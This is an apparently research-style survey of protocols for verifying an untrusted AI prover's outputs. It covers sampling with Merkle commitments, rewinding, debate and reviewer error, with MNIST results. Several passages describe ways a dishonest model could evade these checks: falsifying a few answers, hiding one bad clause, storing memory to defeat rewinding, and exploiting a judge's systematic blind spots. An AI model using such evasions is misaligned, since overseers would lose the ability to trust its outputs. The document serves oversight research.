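
Chen and colleagues showed in July 2026 that one untrusted prover is enough if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the judge together with its answer, and commits to the list with a Merkle tree.
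2. It proves that the program gives the claimed output when it uses the listed answers. The answers are now ordinary data, so an ordinary succinct argument can do this without consulting the judge.
3. The verifier has the prover open some randomly chosen entries, puts the same questions to the judge and compares the answers.

If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must also be false, because a robust computation still gives the correct output when at most that fraction are false. The chance that k random checks all miss the false answers is at most (1 − ε)^k.

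Some programs choose later questions based on earlier answers. One false answer can change the questions that follow, so comparing the list with one from an honest run would count too many differences. Chen and colleagues instead count an answer as false only if it differs from the one the judge would give to the question actually listed.

They also constructed a version without cryptography that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It sorts the questions into d levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels, and runs a separate proof for each level. The prover first sends short checksums of all the lists, which stop it from changing a list between proofs.

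The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the security parameter. Here ℓ is the number of questions in the computation, D its depth (the length of its longest chain of dependent steps) and n the length of the input.

| Protocol | Sound against | Questions to the judge | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no cryptography | all provers | d/ε | d·(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust computation, Merkle tree | bounded provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
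| Judge is a low-degree polynomial | bounded provers | 1 | n |

The term εℓD makes the version without cryptography slow. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, it comes to a million operations per level, although the judge answers only a few hundred questions. The last row is the previous section's protocol with two committed polynomials. This protocol doesn't require the computation to be robust.

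### Rewinding the prover

A hash commitment is necessary when the prover runs on a machine the verifier doesn't control. Companies that oversee their own AI models control the machine, and in October 2026 Guan and colleagues used that control to remove the cryptography. Their verifier saves the model's state and restores it later.

1. The prover receives a challenge, computes its next proof string and keeps it. The verifier saves the prover's state at this moment.
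2. To read a position, the verifier restores the saved state, asks for the symbol at that position and notes the reply.
3. It restores the state again before each further query.

The FRI check at positions 3 and 14 shows why this works. The verifier combines the two values and compares the result with an entry of the next table. If a prover has made no commitment and has already seen the query to position 3, it can invent a value at 14 that passes the check. Restoring the prover to its saved state removes any memory of the earlier query, so its reply can depend only on that state and the position. The replies are therefore the same as if it had written down the whole string in advance.

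The soundness error equals that of the underlying IOP. Using a second prover instead of rewinding is much weaker. In the standard construction, the second prover answers one randomly chosen query and the verifier compares the two replies. With 100 queries, this can reduce the probability of rejecting a false claim by a factor of 100.

For robust computations, the rest follows the pattern of Chen and colleagues. The prover encodes the judge's answers together with the transcript and proves that they lead to the claimed output, and the verifier recovers a random sample of questions and answers from the encoding. The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. After reading the program once, the verifier takes about n + m + 1/ε time per input, where m is the length of the output, which is far less than εℓD for a large computation. The result holds even for provers with unlimited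 computing power, provided the verifier can rewind them.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six of an image's nonzero pixels. It was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation ran the judge on between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ views of the same image and reported whether a majority supported a given digit.

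The experiment used the first 50 test images for which the smallest computation gave the right digit and was at least 12.5% robust. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. A single run had a soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰.

| Views in the computation | Median questions to the judge | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 6,976 times direct evaluation | 4,809 times |
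| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 76 | 3.97 times | 64.8 times |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 78 | 0.39 times | 59.2 times |
| 2²⁶ (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 times | 58.8 times |

The median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80 across all sizes. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. This comparison favours direct evaluation, which took only about 0.23 nanoseconds per view because the classifier's answers had been stored in a table. If a person took one minute per judgement, 67 million judgements would take 128 years without a break, while 80 would take 80 minutes.

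This computation doesn't need a prover, because the verifier could show the judge about 80 random views and estimate the majority directly, as Guan and colleagues point out. The protocol is useful for programs that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, but the experiment includes no such program. It therefore establishes the resources the protocol requires, but gives little evidence about which real tasks are robust.

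In a second experiment, without a judge, a rewindable version of Flock's prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the original, partly because it targets 40 bits of security instead of 128. The timings assume that saving and restoring the prover takes no time, but with a large language model, every restore would require copying the model's state.

### How the number of judgements depends on ε

In the MNIST experiment, the sampling step contributed an error of at most 2⁻⁴¹, and the rest of the error came from other parts of the proof. The number of checks is the smallest k for which (1 − ε)^k is below 2⁻⁴¹.

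| ε | Judgements for an error of 2⁻⁴¹ |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 2,828 |
| 0.001 | 28,405 |

If a lawyer needs five minutes for each question, 80 questions take about seven hours. At ε = 0.001, the 28,405 questions take nearly 2,400 hours, which is more than a working year. If the whole computation involves fewer than 28,405 questions, the verifier might as well put all of them to the lawyer and skip the proof.

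The verifier also has to know ε before choosing the number of checks. In the experiment, Guan and colleagues calculated it from the complete set of answers, which a real overseer would not have. Suppose an overseer assumes ε is 0.3 and makes 80 checks, but falsifying 1% of the answers would be enough to change the output. The checks then have a 45% chance of missing the lie.

For a simple vote on a fixed list of questions, the prover's list of answers solves this problem. If the list shows 80% in favour and the true majority is against, at least 30% of the listed answers must be false. More complicated programs have no such obvious margin, so somebody has to prove that they are robust.

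Even when ε is right, the guarantee covers only the output. The prover can falsify a few answers that don't change the output and still have its proof accepted. Anyone who wants to use the individual answers, such as a list of the laws that each document violates, needs to check them separately.

### When one passage decides

The contract that motivates this work is not robust, because it is acceptable only if every clause is. A prover can therefore hide one ruinous clause by falsifying a single answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma.

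Chen and colleagues reply that people make mistakes anyway, so an output that depends on a few human answers means little. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority. Redundancy protects against random mistakes by the judge, but it doesn't make a dishonest prover easier to catch. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses. With one reviewer per clause, the prover has to falsify one answer in 1,000, or 0.1%. With 11 reviewers per clause, it has to falsify 6 answers in 11,000, or 0.055%, and with 101 reviewers, it has to falsify 51 in 101,000, or 0.050%.

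Adding reviewers forces the prover to falsify more answers, but the total number of answers grows at least as fast. With 11 reviewers, the verifier would need about 5,900 checks to find one of the six false answers with probability 99%, while asking one reviewer about every clause would take only 1,000. Robustness has to come from the question itself, as when the question is whether most of a company's records support a conclusion.

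Debate handles the contract better, because an honest opponent needs to find only the one bad clause. With an honest and capable opponent, the overseer can therefore use debate to check an output that depends on a single passage. An overseer that trusts no model can still use sampling, but only for outputs that many answers support.

### Memory, blind spots and missing descriptions

Rewinding fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. A model that can write to a file, a database or another model's context can record the queries it has already answered and adapt its later replies to them. The saved state also has to include the model's random numbers, and the verifier has to control the hardware and software that take the snapshots. A company can arrange this for its own model in a sealed environment. Its customers can't rewind a model on the company's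 servers, so they would need a hash commitment.

The prover also has to know what the judge will say. In the MNIST experiment, the prover and verifier used the same table of answers, so an honest prover never disagreed with the judge. A model that supervises itself through human judgement has to predict that judgement. If it predicts each answer correctly with probability 95%, it passes all 80 checks less than 2% of the time, even when its output is right. The output is still right because a 30%-robust output doesn't change when 5% of the answers are wrong.

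All these protocols treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Robustness allows for some mistakes. If the judge is wrong on 5% of the questions and 30% of the answers must be false to change the output, a dishonest prover can count the judge's mistakes toward the 30% and falsify only the remaining 25%. The verifier then needs 99 checks instead of 80.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose a lawyer is wrong about 5% of clauses overall but always overlooks one kind of liability. A model that has learned this can fill a contract with clauses of that kind. The prover reports the lawyer's judgements accurately, so every sampled answer matches the lawyer's and the verifier accepts a bad contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge gives wrong answers to some set of questions.

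Finally, the overseer needs a program, or at least precise instructions, that break the task into questions a person can answer. In one version of debate, the prover may propose its own plan and an argument for it, so the caffeine researcher could ask for a plan as well as a result. Even then, a person with enough time must be able to check every step of that argument. None of these protocols applies if an AI system finds an answer by reasoning that no one could follow, however much time they had. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among their open problems.

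### Reviewers who make mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how much a review can still guarantee when the person carrying out the checks sometimes gets them wrong.

Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the reviewer carries it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most

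1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. After each passed check, the reviewer divides the score by an upper bound on the probability that a false claim would pass that check, given the earlier replies. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails. If the reviewer accepts only when the score reaches 100, a false claim is accepted with probability at most 1%, however the model adapts its replies.

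Suppose that a correctly executed check exposes a false claim half the time. A perfect reviewer then needs seven independent checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%. A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten needs eight, because the upper bound on a false claim's chance of passing each check rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Reviewer error affects true claims far more. The reviewer could mistakenly reject a true claim on any of the eight checks, so the guaranteed probability of accepting it is only 0.9⁸, or 43%. A reviewer who is right 99 times out of 100 needs only seven checks, and the guaranteed probability is 0.99⁷, or 93%.

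Sampling with a human judge has the same problem. At ε = 0.3, a reviewer who is right with probability c = 0.9 needs 91 checks to keep the error below 2⁻⁴¹, compared with 80 for a reviewer who never errs. But if every slip shows up as a mismatch, an honest prover passes all 91 only about once in 15,000 attempts, so the verifier would have to tolerate some mismatches. If slips occur independently, 580 checks with up to 81 mismatches allowed keep the error at the same level and reject an honest prover less than 1% of the time. That is about seven times as many checks as a reviewer who never errs would need.

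Each random check must also have a high enough chance of finding an error. The paper gives the example of an organiser who reviews a conference schedule for conflicts by drawing one requirement at random and comparing it with the records. If the schedule violates one of its 200 requirements, each draw has a 0.5% chance of finding the conflict. Even an organiser who makes no mistakes needs 919 passed draws to reach a score of 100, whereas checking the entire list would take 200 steps.

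The value of c must hold for any reply from the model, including replies designed to confuse. A reviewer's average accuracy on ordinary contracts is therefore too optimistic, since a dishonest model will put its errors where reviewers tend to miss them. Earlier experiments that the paper cites support this concern. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had people question a single AI or human adviser who sometimes argued for the wrong answer, and many of their mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2020 Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges found some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

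Smaller checks can still help if they are much easier to carry out. In the paper's calculation for a product of two matrices, five short random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, but multiplying the matrices once with the same total effort does not. This result depends on assumptions about how demanding each task is for a person. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the reviewer, so they don't estimate c for people.
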